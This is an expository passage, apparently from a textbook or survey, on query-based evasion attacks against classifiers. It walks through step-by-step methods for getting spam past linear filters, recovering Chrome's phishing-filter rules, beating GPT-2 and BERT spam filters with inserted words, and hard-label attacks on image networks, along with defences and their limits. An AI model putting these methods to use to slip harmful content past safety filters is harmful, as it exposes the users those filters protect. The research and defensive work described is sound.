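If every feature can take any real value, the attacker can measure the weights of a linear classifier one by one. The starting point is a sign witness, a pair of inputs s^+ and s^− that differ in only one feature and have different labels, s^+ being the malicious one. Since s^+ scores above T and s^− does not, and only feature f differs,

w_f (s_f^+ − s_f^−) > 0

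The weight is therefore positive if the malicious input has the higher value, and negative if it has the lower one.

To find a sign witness, the attacker starts at x^+ and changes the features one at a time to their values in x^−. The label has to change at some step, and finding that step takes at most n queries. In the toy filter, suppose x^+ is the ideal message "lottery winner" and x^− is a message containing only "agenda". The attacker removes "winner", and the filter still blocks the message, which now scores 4. The attacker then removes "lottery", which lowers the score to 0, and the message passes. The last two messages are a sign witness for "lottery", whose weight must be positive.

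The attacker can't discover the size of that weight, because doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every label unchanged. Only the ratios matter, so the attacker sets the weight of "lottery" to 1 and measures the others against it, as follows.

1. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search. "Lottery" is at 1 in the malicious message of the pair and at 0 in the benign one. The attacker tries 0.5, which is benign, then 0.75, which is malicious, and keeps halving the interval. The search closes in on 0.5.
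2. The attacker moves a known distance away from the boundary, lowering "lottery" by 1 to −0.5. The message is benign, and in the attacker's units its gap is 1. A word cannot really occur minus half a time, but the method assumes that it can.
3. From this message, the attacker changes each of the other features until the label flips. The attacker moves in steps that grow exponentially until the flip occurs, then uses binary search to locate it. "Winner" has to rise by 2, so its weight is 1/2. "Raffle" has to rise by 4, so its weight is 1/4. "Agenda" has to fall by 4, so its weight is −1/4.

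The estimates are (1, 1/2, −1/4, 1/4), which are the true weights (4, 2, −1, 1) divided by 4.

If a feature's weight is zero, changing it in the third step will never flip the label, so the attacker needs to know when to give up. That would normally require some idea of how small the weights can be, but Lowd and Meek used the prices instead. If the ratio of a feature's weight to that of "lottery" is below the smallest ratio between any two prices, changing that feature moves the score less per unit of cost than changing "lottery" does. It can't be the best feature to change, so the attacker can treat its weight as zero.

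After estimating the weights, the attacker changes only the feature with the highest |w_i|/a_i. One feature is enough because no other can lower the score by more for the same cost. With unit costs of (8, 2, 1, 1), the estimated ratios are 1/8 for "lottery" and 1/4 for each of the other words, so the attacker can choose any of those three. Starting from the ideal message, the attacker adds occurrences of "agenda" until the label turns benign, which happens at four. The cost is 4, the same as the MAC that an attacker with the full model would calculate.

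The measurements are never perfectly accurate, so the theorem allows for a tolerance ε. (This is an allowance for error, not the ε that limits changes to images.) Linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable under linear cost functions, for any ε above zero. Errors enter in two places. The attacker measures each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε/4, and may therefore choose a feature that is slightly worse than the best one. The final search then overshoots the boundary by up to the same factor. Together, the errors multiply the cost by at most

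(1 + ε/4)² = 1 + ε/2 + ε²/16

which is less than 1 + ε as long as ε is below 8. For a tolerance of 10 percent, the actual excess is at most about 5 percent.

Binary search needs few queries because each one halves the remaining uncertainty. The number of queries per feature grows with the logarithms of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights. If each feature takes 20 queries, 1,000 features take about 20,000. An attacker who knows how many digits the classifier's parameters have can recover the weights exactly, up to a common scale, by continuing each search until only one value is possible.

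Nelson and colleagues later showed that the attacker can search outward from the ideal message along each feature without measuring the weights. This approach also works beyond linear classifiers. The advantage of measuring the weights is that a spammer can reuse the measurements for every later message to that filter, but would have to repeat a direct search for each one.

### Why yes-or-no features are harder

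A word is either present or absent, so the attacker has no intermediate values to search. The attacker can add or remove the word and see whether the label changes, but it will change only if the rest of the message already puts the score close enough to the threshold. An attacker who sees only labels therefore learns little from adding "agenda" to "lottery winner".

To learn the sign of a weight, the attacker needs a sign witness for that feature. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. This means the problem is NP-hard, like finding the minimum cost camouflage, but a proposed witness is quick to check.

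Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the integers in a list add up to exactly a target t. They turn this into a question about a classifier by giving each integer its own word, with the integer as the word's weight, and setting the threshold to t. They then add one extra word with a weight between 0 and 1, such as 0.5.

Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 8. A message with the first two words scores 8, which is benign. Adding the extra word raises the score to 8.5, which is malicious. The two messages form a sign witness for the extra word, and the witness exists because 3 + 5 = 8. If the target is 10, the original words can produce only the scores 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. None of these crosses the threshold when the extra word adds 0.5, so the extra word has no sign witness.

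The same reasoning applies to any list of integers. In a sign witness for the extra word, the benign message must score at most t but more than t − 0.5. Its score is a whole number, so it must be t, which means the integers for its words add up to t. Conversely, any integers from the list that add up to t give a benign message that the extra word makes malicious. A fast way to test whether a sign witness exists would therefore solve the subset-sum problem. Checking a proposed witness takes only two queries.

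This difficulty is computational, so even someone who could read every weight in the constructed classifier would face it. An attacker limited to queries may also need an enormous number of them to identify the classifier. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (2014) cites an earlier proof that learning a linear classifier on n yes-or-no features takes at least about 2^(n−o(n)) membership queries, even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The term o(n) grows more slowly than n, so this is not far from trying every possible input.

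The contrast with continuous features also appears in learning theory. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) shows that a learner with positive examples and membership queries can efficiently learn linear classifiers over real-valued features, but not over yes-or-no features. With real values, the learner can query any point in the space, including points very close to the boundary, whereas yes-or-no features limit it to the corners of a cube.

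### Editing a benign message back towards the spam

An attacker can find a low-cost evasion without knowing all the weights, or even all their signs. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for yes-or-no features starts with the benign message x^− and edits it towards the ideal message x^A, querying the classifier to check each edit. It assumes the uniform cost function, so a message's cost is the number of "changes", meaning words added to or deleted from x^A.

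The attacker tries two kinds of edit:

- Undo one change. If the message is still benign, keep the edit.
- Undo two changes and make one new change in their place. If the message is still benign, keep the edit.

Every successful edit lowers the cost by 1. The attacker tries all the possible edits repeatedly and stops after a complete pass in which none succeeds. Each pass needs fewer than n³ queries, and at most n passes can include a successful edit, so the total is polynomial in n. That total is still large for a filter with many thousands of words, and Lowd and Meek used a version that needs fewer queries in their spam experiments.

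In the toy filter, suppose the attacker starts with the message "agenda", which differs from "lottery winner" by two deletions and one addition. Putting "lottery" back gives a score of 3, so the filter blocks the message and the attacker takes the word out again. Putting "winner" back gives a score of 1, which passes. Removing "agenda" then raises the score to 2, which also passes. After three queries the attacker has the message "winner", which is the optimum.

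The next example, unlike that one, needs replacements. Suppose the ideal message has a gap of 5. The starting message contains five changes, which lower the score by 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. An unused change would lower it by 5. The attacker doesn't know any of these numbers and sees only whether each edited message passes.

| Edit | Remaining changes | Total reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
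| Start | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Undo a 2 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Replace two 1s with the 5 | 5, 2, 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Undo the 2 | 5, 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Undo the remaining 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

After the first edit, the four remaining changes lower the score by exactly 5, so the attacker can't undo any of them alone. Without replacements, the search would end there, at four times the optimal cost. If the attacker had undone two of the changes worth 1 first, the search would have ended with three changes. The result could be far worse in a larger problem. A hundred changes worth 1 each could close a gap of 100, and the attacker couldn't undo any of them, even if one unused change worth 100 would have been enough.

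The method doesn't always find the fewest changes. Suppose the attacker must lower the score by at least 10 and has made three changes that lower it by 4 each, while two unused changes would lower it by 5 each. Undoing one change leaves a reduction of 8, and replacing two of the 4s with a 5 leaves 9. Neither is enough, so the attacker stops with three changes, although the two unused ones would have sufficed.

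### Why the cost stays below twice the optimum

Lowd and Meek proved that linear classifiers with yes-or-no features are ACRE 2-learnable under uniform costs. Their conference poster gives a slightly stronger guarantee, that the final cost must be less than twice the optimum. This holds because if the attacker is using too many changes, two of them must be weak enough for one good change to replace both.

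The argument is simplest when the final message and the optimal message have no changes in common. Suppose the optimal message uses m changes and the attacker has stopped with 2m or more. Together, the optimal changes lower the score by at least the gap g, so at least one of them lowers it by g/m or more. The attacker's changes lower it by a total of W, which is also at least g because the message is classified as benign. None of the attacker's changes raises the score, because the attacker would already have undone any that did.

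Now put 2m of the attacker's changes into m pairs. The pairs have a combined effect of at most W, so the weakest pair has an effect of at most W/m. If the attacker replaces that pair with the best change from the optimum, the new reduction in score is at least

W − W/m + g/m = W(1 − 1/m) + g/m ≥ g(1 − 1/m) + g/m = g

The edited message would therefore pass. This is a contradiction, because the attacker stops only when every such replacement fails, so the attacker must have fewer than 2m changes.

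If the two messages share some changes, those changes can stay. Once their effect is subtracted from the gap, the same argument applies to the remaining changes. If the attacker's message includes every change in the optimum, any extra changes are unnecessary, and the attacker would already have undone them.

The proof requires every word change to have the same cost, because otherwise replacing two changes with one can raise the total. In the toy filter with costs of (8, 2, 1, 1), for example, deleting "lottery" costs 8, while the other three possible changes cost 4 together. Lowd and Meek gave no guarantee for yes-or-no features with unequal costs.

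### What the algorithms take for granted

Both algorithms need a classifier that stays the same throughout the search and always gives the same answer to the same query. If the filter mistakenly lets one message through during a binary search, the attacker discards the part of the interval that contains the boundary and uses the remaining queries to search in the wrong place. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question and also asked whether what an attacker learns would still be useful after the operator retrains the filter.

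A defender could add randomness on purpose. Vorobeychik and Li analyse a defender who uses one classifier with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, choosing afresh for each input. If the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, then even an attacker with unlimited examples can't build a single copy with an error rate below

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

If the two classifiers disagree on 10 percent of inputs and the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the attacker's copy will be wrong 5 percent of the time. But two classifiers that often disagree can't both be accurate, so more randomness usually means more mistakes on ordinary mail.

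The attacker must also be able to submit any input, and as many inputs as the search requires. Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker could learn from passive observation alone when test queries are impractical. Even when queries are easy to send, they can expose the attacker. Nelson and colleagues point out that a search starting from the ideal message makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer, because the queries resemble the attack. They ignore this risk because they want to know how vulnerable a classifier is to the best possible attack, but a real spammer might not be able to ignore it.

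The linear cost function is another simplification. It measures the change to each feature separately, so replacing a word with a synonym counts as both a deletion and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik later addressed this weakness.

Lowd and Meek were most explicit about the assumption that the attacker knows the features. They called it an idealisation to suppose that an attacker can submit queries as feature vectors and assign costs to them. In many settings an attacker can guess the features well. A spammer, for instance, can assume that a filter uses words as features. In other settings, the attacker may not know how the classifier turns an object into numbers, and so can't construct the inputs the search needs. In their tests on real spam filters, they relaxed this assumption by letting the attacker change only words from lists that a spammer could easily guess.

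## Tests of query and word-adding attacks on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested their algorithm for yes-or-no features on two filters trained on the Hotmail messages, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. They had proved that the algorithm changes at most twice the minimum number of features needed to get a spam message past the filter, but the proof doesn't establish how close to the minimum a typical search gets or whether a spammer could practically make the required number of queries.

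### Disguising a single message

Lowd and Meek set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10 percent of the legitimate mail in the test set. Few users would accept that rate, though they attribute part of it to volunteers who labelled similar messages inconsistently. The simulated spammer could change only English words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words that the filters used as features, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 English words chosen at random. Each word added or obscured counted as one change.

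They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list, starting each run from one spam and one legitimate message. They then compared the results with the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), which they could calculate because they had the filters' weights.

The simple version of the algorithm could take more than a billion queries in one pass with 23,000 words available and a starting message that differs from the spam by 300 of them. Lowd and Meek used a faster version that records which changes have failed and tests far fewer pairs of changes, while keeping the guarantee.

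| Filter | Word list | Median cost (words) | Median cost ÷ MAC | Worst cost ÷ MAC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 1.5 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.105 | 1.5 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.120 | 1.5 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 1.5 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.108 | 1.5 | 10,000 |
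| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.158 | 1.5 | 9,000 |

A ratio of 1.167 means, for example, changing seven words when six would have been enough. Even the worst runs changed only 50 percent more words than the minimum. Attacks using the shorter lists took at most about a tenth as many queries as those using the dictionary. The median number of words changed rose by only 2 against the maximum entropy filter and by 8 to 11 against naive Bayes. Some runs took far more queries or word changes than the median. The longest search against naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million queries, and the largest disguise changed 761 words.

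These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not start. The spammer first had to swap words between the bodies of the two starting messages until a single word changed the label. This failed in 16.3 percent of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of the maximum entropy runs, probably because features outside the body, such as those from the headers, had too much influence on the label. The attack therefore failed to start more often on the maximum entropy filter, even though that filter looks weaker in the table. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or trying another pair of messages. That seems likely, but they didn't measure how many extra queries it would take.

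### Words that work for any message

A spammer with many different messages would prefer one list of "good words" to add to all of them. In their companion paper on good word attacks, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through. They rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 is then enough to get that message and every lower-scoring one past the filter.

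In a passive attack, the spammer gets no feedback and has to guess which words are good. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Common English words worked, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best guesses were words much more common in ordinary English than in spam, which a spammer can find by comparing public collections of each.

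The number of words the spammer needed depended heavily on the collection they came from. With words from Reuters news articles, the spammer needed 112 to beat naive Bayes but 735 to beat the maximum entropy filter. With words from 1992 posts on USENET, an early system of internet discussion groups, it took 257 to beat naive Bayes and 149 to beat the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use could have beaten both with about 256 words from a collection of spoken English.

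In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages. They start with a message that the filter only just blocks, add one dictionary word at a time, and keep the "good words" that get it delivered. The "first-N" attack stops once it has enough good words. The "best-N" attack also compares the good words with spammy ones to find the strongest.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
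|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was much easier to beat than naive Bayes when the attacker had feedback, but harder to beat without it. It had a few features with very negative weights, which help only an attacker who can find them. The strongest covered 63 percent of the median gap, compared with 13 percent for the strongest in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained another maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Without an attack, the original maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, so an operator who chose a filter on ordinary accuracy would have picked the one that is easier to attack with feedback.

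### Retraining on the attack

Lowd and Meek then disguised the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, adding good words one at a time until each spam message passed the filter or had 100 extra words. They added these messages to the training data, retrained the filters, and tested them on another 5,000 messages.

Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63 percent less spam under the first-N attack and 87 percent less under the best-N attack. The maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99 percent less under either attack. After retraining, the largest reduction was 0.15 percent, and in the other cases the filters blocked slightly more spam than they had originally.

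This test favours the operator because the spammer used the same word lists before and after retraining, and because Lowd and Meek chose the weight for the attack messages that worked best on test data. They acknowledge that the defence depends on speed, and "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### One short spam against two filters

In 2004, Wittel and Wu got very different results from two filters. They took one very short spam message advertising anti-spyware software and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each of several lengths. One of the filters, CRM114, caught every version.

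SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common English words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 messages "unsure". With 100 words added, it labelled 943 as legitimate and the rest "unsure". Training it on the original spam reduced the number labelled legitimate only to 735.

Random dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes, though the spammer needed more of them. With 400 added, SpamBayes labelled 858 of the 1,000 messages as legitimate. This conflicts with Lowd and Meek's finding that such words backfire, and with an earlier test by Graham-Cumming, in which only 0.04 percent of spams padded with random words got through. Wittel and Wu suggested that the training mail or the scoring methods might explain the difference. The training mail seems a good candidate, since a filter learns to treat random words as signs of spam only if it has seen them in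 spam.

Their test used a single source message, so it can't show how often padding works in general. Graham-Cumming also reports a criticism that the test emails had minimal headers, even though most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Padding spam with legitimate words works on a linear filter because their scores offset those of spammy words in a single sum. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, tried splitting each message into parts and blocking it if any part looked like spam. Their most successful method sorted the words into spammy, neutral and legitimate groups. The added words mostly end up in the legitimate group, where they can't offset the spammy ones.

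They tested this on 36,674 emails in date order, training on each batch and testing on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in each test batch and adjusted every filter so that 90 percent of the messages it blocked were spam. The table gives recall, the share of spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | Recall with no added words | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
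| Split by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Split into top and bottom halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

These figures understate the attack's effect, because half of the spam had no added words. If naive Bayes still caught nearly all of that half, its recall of 0.500 means it missed almost every disguised message. By the same reasoning, the filter that split messages by type of word caught nearly nine in ten of the disguised messages.

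The filter that split each message into top and bottom halves was easier to defeat. Its recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506 when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the text instead of adding them at the end. They also simulated a spammer who knew the training mail and the selected features and added every available good word to every spam. Recall fell to 0.743 for the filter that split by type of word and to 0.057 for logistic regression. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes in that case.

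Retraining helped here too, and after enough of it, adding good words made a message more likely to be blocked. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that retraining works only if the spammer keeps using the same words, whereas their splitting method didn't need to see any attacks in training. With no attack, though, the filter that split by type of word missed 3.7 percent of spam, compared with 1.4 percent for logistic regression.

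An operator could go further and ignore words that suggest an email is legitimate. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presents a filter with no negative weights, which rules out good word attacks because no added word can lower the spam score. A spammer can still remove or misspell the words that raise the score. The approach can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spammy words alone, added words had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72 percent of spam.

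### Neural filters

Adding good words still works to some extent against neural networks. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, added a legitimate sentence to each of 3,247 spam messages. The number missed by a simple feed-forward network rose from 37 to 594, while the number missed by an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, rose only from 39 to 90.

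Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, got stronger results with filters built on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They chose good words using a different classifier and inserted them at various points in each spam. Every spam got past the filters when the words were at the start of the message, but words at the end had little effect. On one collection, filters missed 1.5 to 5.4 percent of spam with the words at the end, compared with 0.9 to 3.5 percent without an attack.

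Tang and Li attribute this to the way language models use early context to interpret later text. But their filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, which suggests a simpler explanation. Words added at the start push most of the sales pitch past that limit, and the filters never read words added at the end of a long message.

### The price of a test message

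Whether an active attack is worthwhile depends on how much mail the spammer wants to deliver. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 test emails would be reasonable for a spammer trying to get 10 million past the filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

By that standard, the best-N attack is feasible against a large mail provider, but it may not be worth the effort. Against the maximum entropy filter, it used about 65,000 more test messages than the first-N attack to shorten the list from 20 words to 9. Sending eleven extra words takes almost no extra effort, so the first-N attack looks like the better choice unless those words put readers off.

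Searching for a few word changes that get a single message past the filter is harder to justify. The search took a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and word list, and the spammer would have to repeat it for each new message. A list of good words works for many messages, though only until the operator retrains the filter.

Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 test messages to a single user to find a small set of effective words. An operator could make testing harder by having the filter give inconsistent answers, but Lowd and Meek expected spammers to repeat each test and average the results.

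### A phishing filter on the user's computer

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier doesn't have to limit queries. Google's Chrome browser included a filter for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal personal information such as passwords. The filter ran on the user's computer, so anyone could examine it. In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues fully recovered 84.8 percent of its 2,130 scoring rules. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 evaded the filter in the latest version of Chrome at the time.

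Chrome, which had over a billion users at the time, also checked addresses against a list of known phishing sites, so the filter mattered most for new pages not yet on the list. Liang and colleagues reviewed the available defences, including hiding the filter's code, and concluded that protecting a classifier that runs on the user's computer was still an open problem.

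## Query attacks beyond linear classifiers

When features are continuous, Lowd and Meek's attacker measures the weights of a linear classifier one by one. That works only if the boundary is flat, and many detectors have curved boundaries. An anomaly detector, for example, may accept any network traffic within a fixed distance of normal traffic, so its boundary is a sphere. Nelson and colleagues extended the evasion problem to such classifiers in a 2010 preprint and a 2012 journal article. Their attacker still sees only labels and wants an input labeled benign whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

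### Evasion without a map of the boundary

Their results cover classifiers for which either the malicious or the benign class is a convex set. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ball is convex and a ring is not. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. The anomaly detector has a convex benign class, and a filter that flags a message only when several linear scores all exceed their thresholds has a convex malicious class.

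Learning the whole boundary of a convex set is usually infeasible. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features. But the attacker cares only about the part of the boundary nearest the ideal instance x^A, and needs only an upper and a lower bound on the MAC. The upper bound is the lowest cost of any benign input found so far. The lower bound is a cost up to which every input must be malicious. The attacker can stop once the upper bound is at most 1 + ε times the lower bound.

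### Checking the corners

Suppose the malicious class is convex and the attacker has the same linear cost function as in Lowd and Meek's work, a weighted l_1 cost. The inputs with cost at most C form a ball around x^A, which is a diamond with two features and an octahedron with three. With D features, the ball has 2D corners. Each corner differs from x^A in a single feature i, which is raised or lowered by C/a_i, where a_i is that feature's weight in the cost function.

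Nelson and colleagues prove that if some input with cost C is benign, at least one corner is benign too. This holds because every such input is a weighted average of corners. For example, if two features each have a cost of 1 per unit, the change (3, −1) has cost 4 and equals three quarters of (4, 0) plus one quarter of (0, −4). If both corners were malicious, convexity would make every point between them malicious, including (3, −1).

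The attacker can therefore rule out infinitely many inputs with 2D queries. If all the corners at cost C are malicious, so is every input that costs C or less, and C becomes the new lower bound. If any corner is benign, C becomes the new upper bound. This also means the attacker gains nothing by spreading the change over several features, just as with an l_1 cost and a linear classifier.

In each round the attacker tests the geometric mean of the two bounds, which replaces their ratio with its square root. If the ratio starts at G, the number of rounds is

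L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

For example, a classifier might have 100 features, with an upper bound that starts at 1,024 times the lower bound and ε = 0.1. Dividing log₂ 1,024, which is 10, by log₂ 1.1, which is about 0.1375, gives about 73. The base-2 logarithm of 73 is about 6.2, which rounds up to L = 7. Over the seven rounds, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound falls from 1,024 to 32, 5.7, 2.4, 1.5, 1.24, 1.11 and 1.06. Each round takes at most 200 queries, so the whole search takes at most 1,400.

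The attacker can often use fewer queries by ending a round at the first benign corner and then dropping every direction that turned out malicious at that cost. Since x^A is also malicious, convexity means that no lower-cost benign input lies between it and a malicious corner.

### The best possible search

This search covers all directions in parallel, and in the worst case it needs a number of queries proportional to L × D. Searching in parallel wastes queries on some shapes of malicious class, while searching one direction at a time wastes them on others. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, combine the two approaches. Their attacker takes about √L steps of binary search along one direction, then checks the other directions at the lower bound those steps suggest. This reduces the worst case to O(L + √L·D) queries, where O means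 that constant factors are left out.

The combined search saves queries only when the attacker wants high precision. With L = 7, the constants cancel out the saving, and the worst case is still about 1,400 queries. Coming within a factor of 1.00001 of the MAC raises L to 20, and the combined search then lowers the worst case from 4,000 queries to about 2,000.

No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than max(D, L) queries, which is 100 in the example. At least L queries are necessary because binary search is the fastest way to narrow the bounds. The attacker also needs at least D queries because, after D queries or fewer, the inputs they know to be malicious all lie in a flat slice of the space. The malicious class might barely extend beyond that slice, and then some benign inputs would be as close to x^A as the starting lower bound allows.

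The method adapts easily to some practical limits. If the attacker cannot change a feature, the search skips that feature's two corners. An attacker with no benign input to start from can test corners at rapidly increasing norms until one is benign. A feature with zero weight in the norm is a bigger problem, because an evasion that uses none of the budget might lie at any distance along that feature.

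### When the benign class is convex

The corner test fails if only the benign class is convex. For instance, a spherical benign region can overlap the middle of one face of the l_1 ball without reaching a corner. Nelson and colleagues instead have the attacker explore the benign region from the inside, using a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala.

To test a cost C, the attacker starts from a known benign input and takes a random walk that collects samples spread evenly over the benign region. If any sample has cost C or less, C is a new upper bound. If none does, the attacker cuts the region through the average of the samples and discards the side that cannot contain such an input. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. If the attacker still finds no such input after many cuts, the benign region almost certainly contains none.

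The attack makes about D cuts, each cut needs about D samples, and each sample takes about D³ steps of the random walk. The total is O*(D⁵) queries, where O* omits logarithmic factors as well as constants. This counts as efficient in theory because it is polynomial, but for 100 features D⁵ is ten billion, which is more test messages than any spammer could send.

### Why straight-line distance is harder

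With a convex malicious class, replacing the l_1 cost with l_2 makes the problem much harder. Suppose the attacker raises and lowers each feature by 1 in turn, and all 2D inputs are malicious. Convexity then shows that everything in the l_1 ball with those corners is malicious. But the middle of a face of that ball is much closer to x^A than the corners are. It is the point at which every feature has changed by 1/D, so its straight-line distance is

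√(D × 1/D²) = 1/√D

The largest l_2 ball that fits inside therefore has a radius of 1/√D. With 100 features that is 0.1, so a benign input might be only slightly more than 0.1 away, even though the attacker has tested every feature out to a distance of 1.

To do better, the attacker has to test more directions. Guaranteeing a result within 10 percent of the MAC requires that every possible direction lie within about 25 degrees of a tested one. Covering a space with many features this way takes an enormous number of tests, because most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at least

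[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10³⁷. Even coming within a factor of two takes about 1.3 million.

| Cost | Queries if the malicious class is convex | Queries if the benign class is convex |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | O(L + √L·D) | O*(D⁵) |
| l_2 | Exponential in D for any fixed ε | Polynomial, by the same randomised method |
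| l_∞ | Exponential in D for any fixed ε below 1 | Polynomial, by the same randomised method |

### Label-only attacks on deep networks

The classes of a deep network need not be convex, so none of these algorithms comes with a guarantee there. Researchers developed label-only attacks on image classifiers anyway. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published an early one, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe it as a random walk along the decision boundary:

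1. The attacker starts with an image that the network already labels as the attacker wants, however different it looks from the original.
2. The attacker moves a little way in a random direction along the boundary and a little way towards the original.
3. If the network still gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise the attacker tries another random direction.

The walk is slow because the attacker learns almost nothing from earlier answers. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, makes better use of them:

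1. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search along the line between the wrongly labelled image and the original.
2. The attacker submits many slightly altered copies of the boundary image. Comparing the changes that produced the wrong label with those that did not gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly across the boundary.
3. The attacker moves in that direction, then repeats the binary search towards the original, which should end at a closer point on the boundary.

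Against a linear classifier, the direction HopSkipJump estimates would be that of the weight vector. The attack is in effect a noisy version of Lowd and Meek's measurements that estimates all the weights at once. The attacker repeats the estimate because a network's decision boundary is curved.

Xu and colleagues search for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. Their attack, ARS-OPT, uses momentum, so each step also depends on the direction of earlier ones. One version saves queries by drawing its random changes only from a smaller space of about 9,400 dimensions. Another, PARS-OPT, uses information from surrogate classifiers. They tested the attacks against the Inception-v4 network on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the average l_2 size of the change after a given number of queries.

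| Attack | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 | Chosen label, 2,000 | Chosen label, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 32.95 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 15.37 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 17.23 |

Each image has 268,203 pixel values, so a change of 3.92 spread evenly would alter each value by less than 1 percent of its range. The surrogates helped most when the attacker had few queries.

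Attackers need far fewer queries under an l_∞ budget. The best l_∞ change against a linear classifier moves every feature by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find out which pixels to raise and which to lower. RayS, an attack from 2020, first moves all the pixels the same way. It then reverses blocks of pixels, starting with large ones, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, start from a better pattern, computed from the image without any queries. They tested attacks on a ResNet-50 network using 200 ImageNet images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of images for which each attack produced a wrong label.

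| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With the same l_∞ budget, the attack also fooled four commercial image-labelling services, run by Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. It succeeded on 75 to 100 percent of the test images, depending on the service, and successful attacks took about 20 queries on average.

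Forcing one particular wrong label is harder. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a photograph of the target class and uses it to choose the starting pattern. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 14.4 percent of images within 500 queries and 81.0 percent within 5,000. On ImageNet it reached only 40.2 percent within 5,000, even though each pixel could change by 0.2 instead of 0.03. Giving the attacker 30 photographs of the target class raised that figure to 77.4 percent. HopSkipJump improved steadily up to 5,000 queries in these tests, so its flat results in the table above may be partly due to how Liu and colleagues ran it.

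### Why worst-case hardness offers little protection

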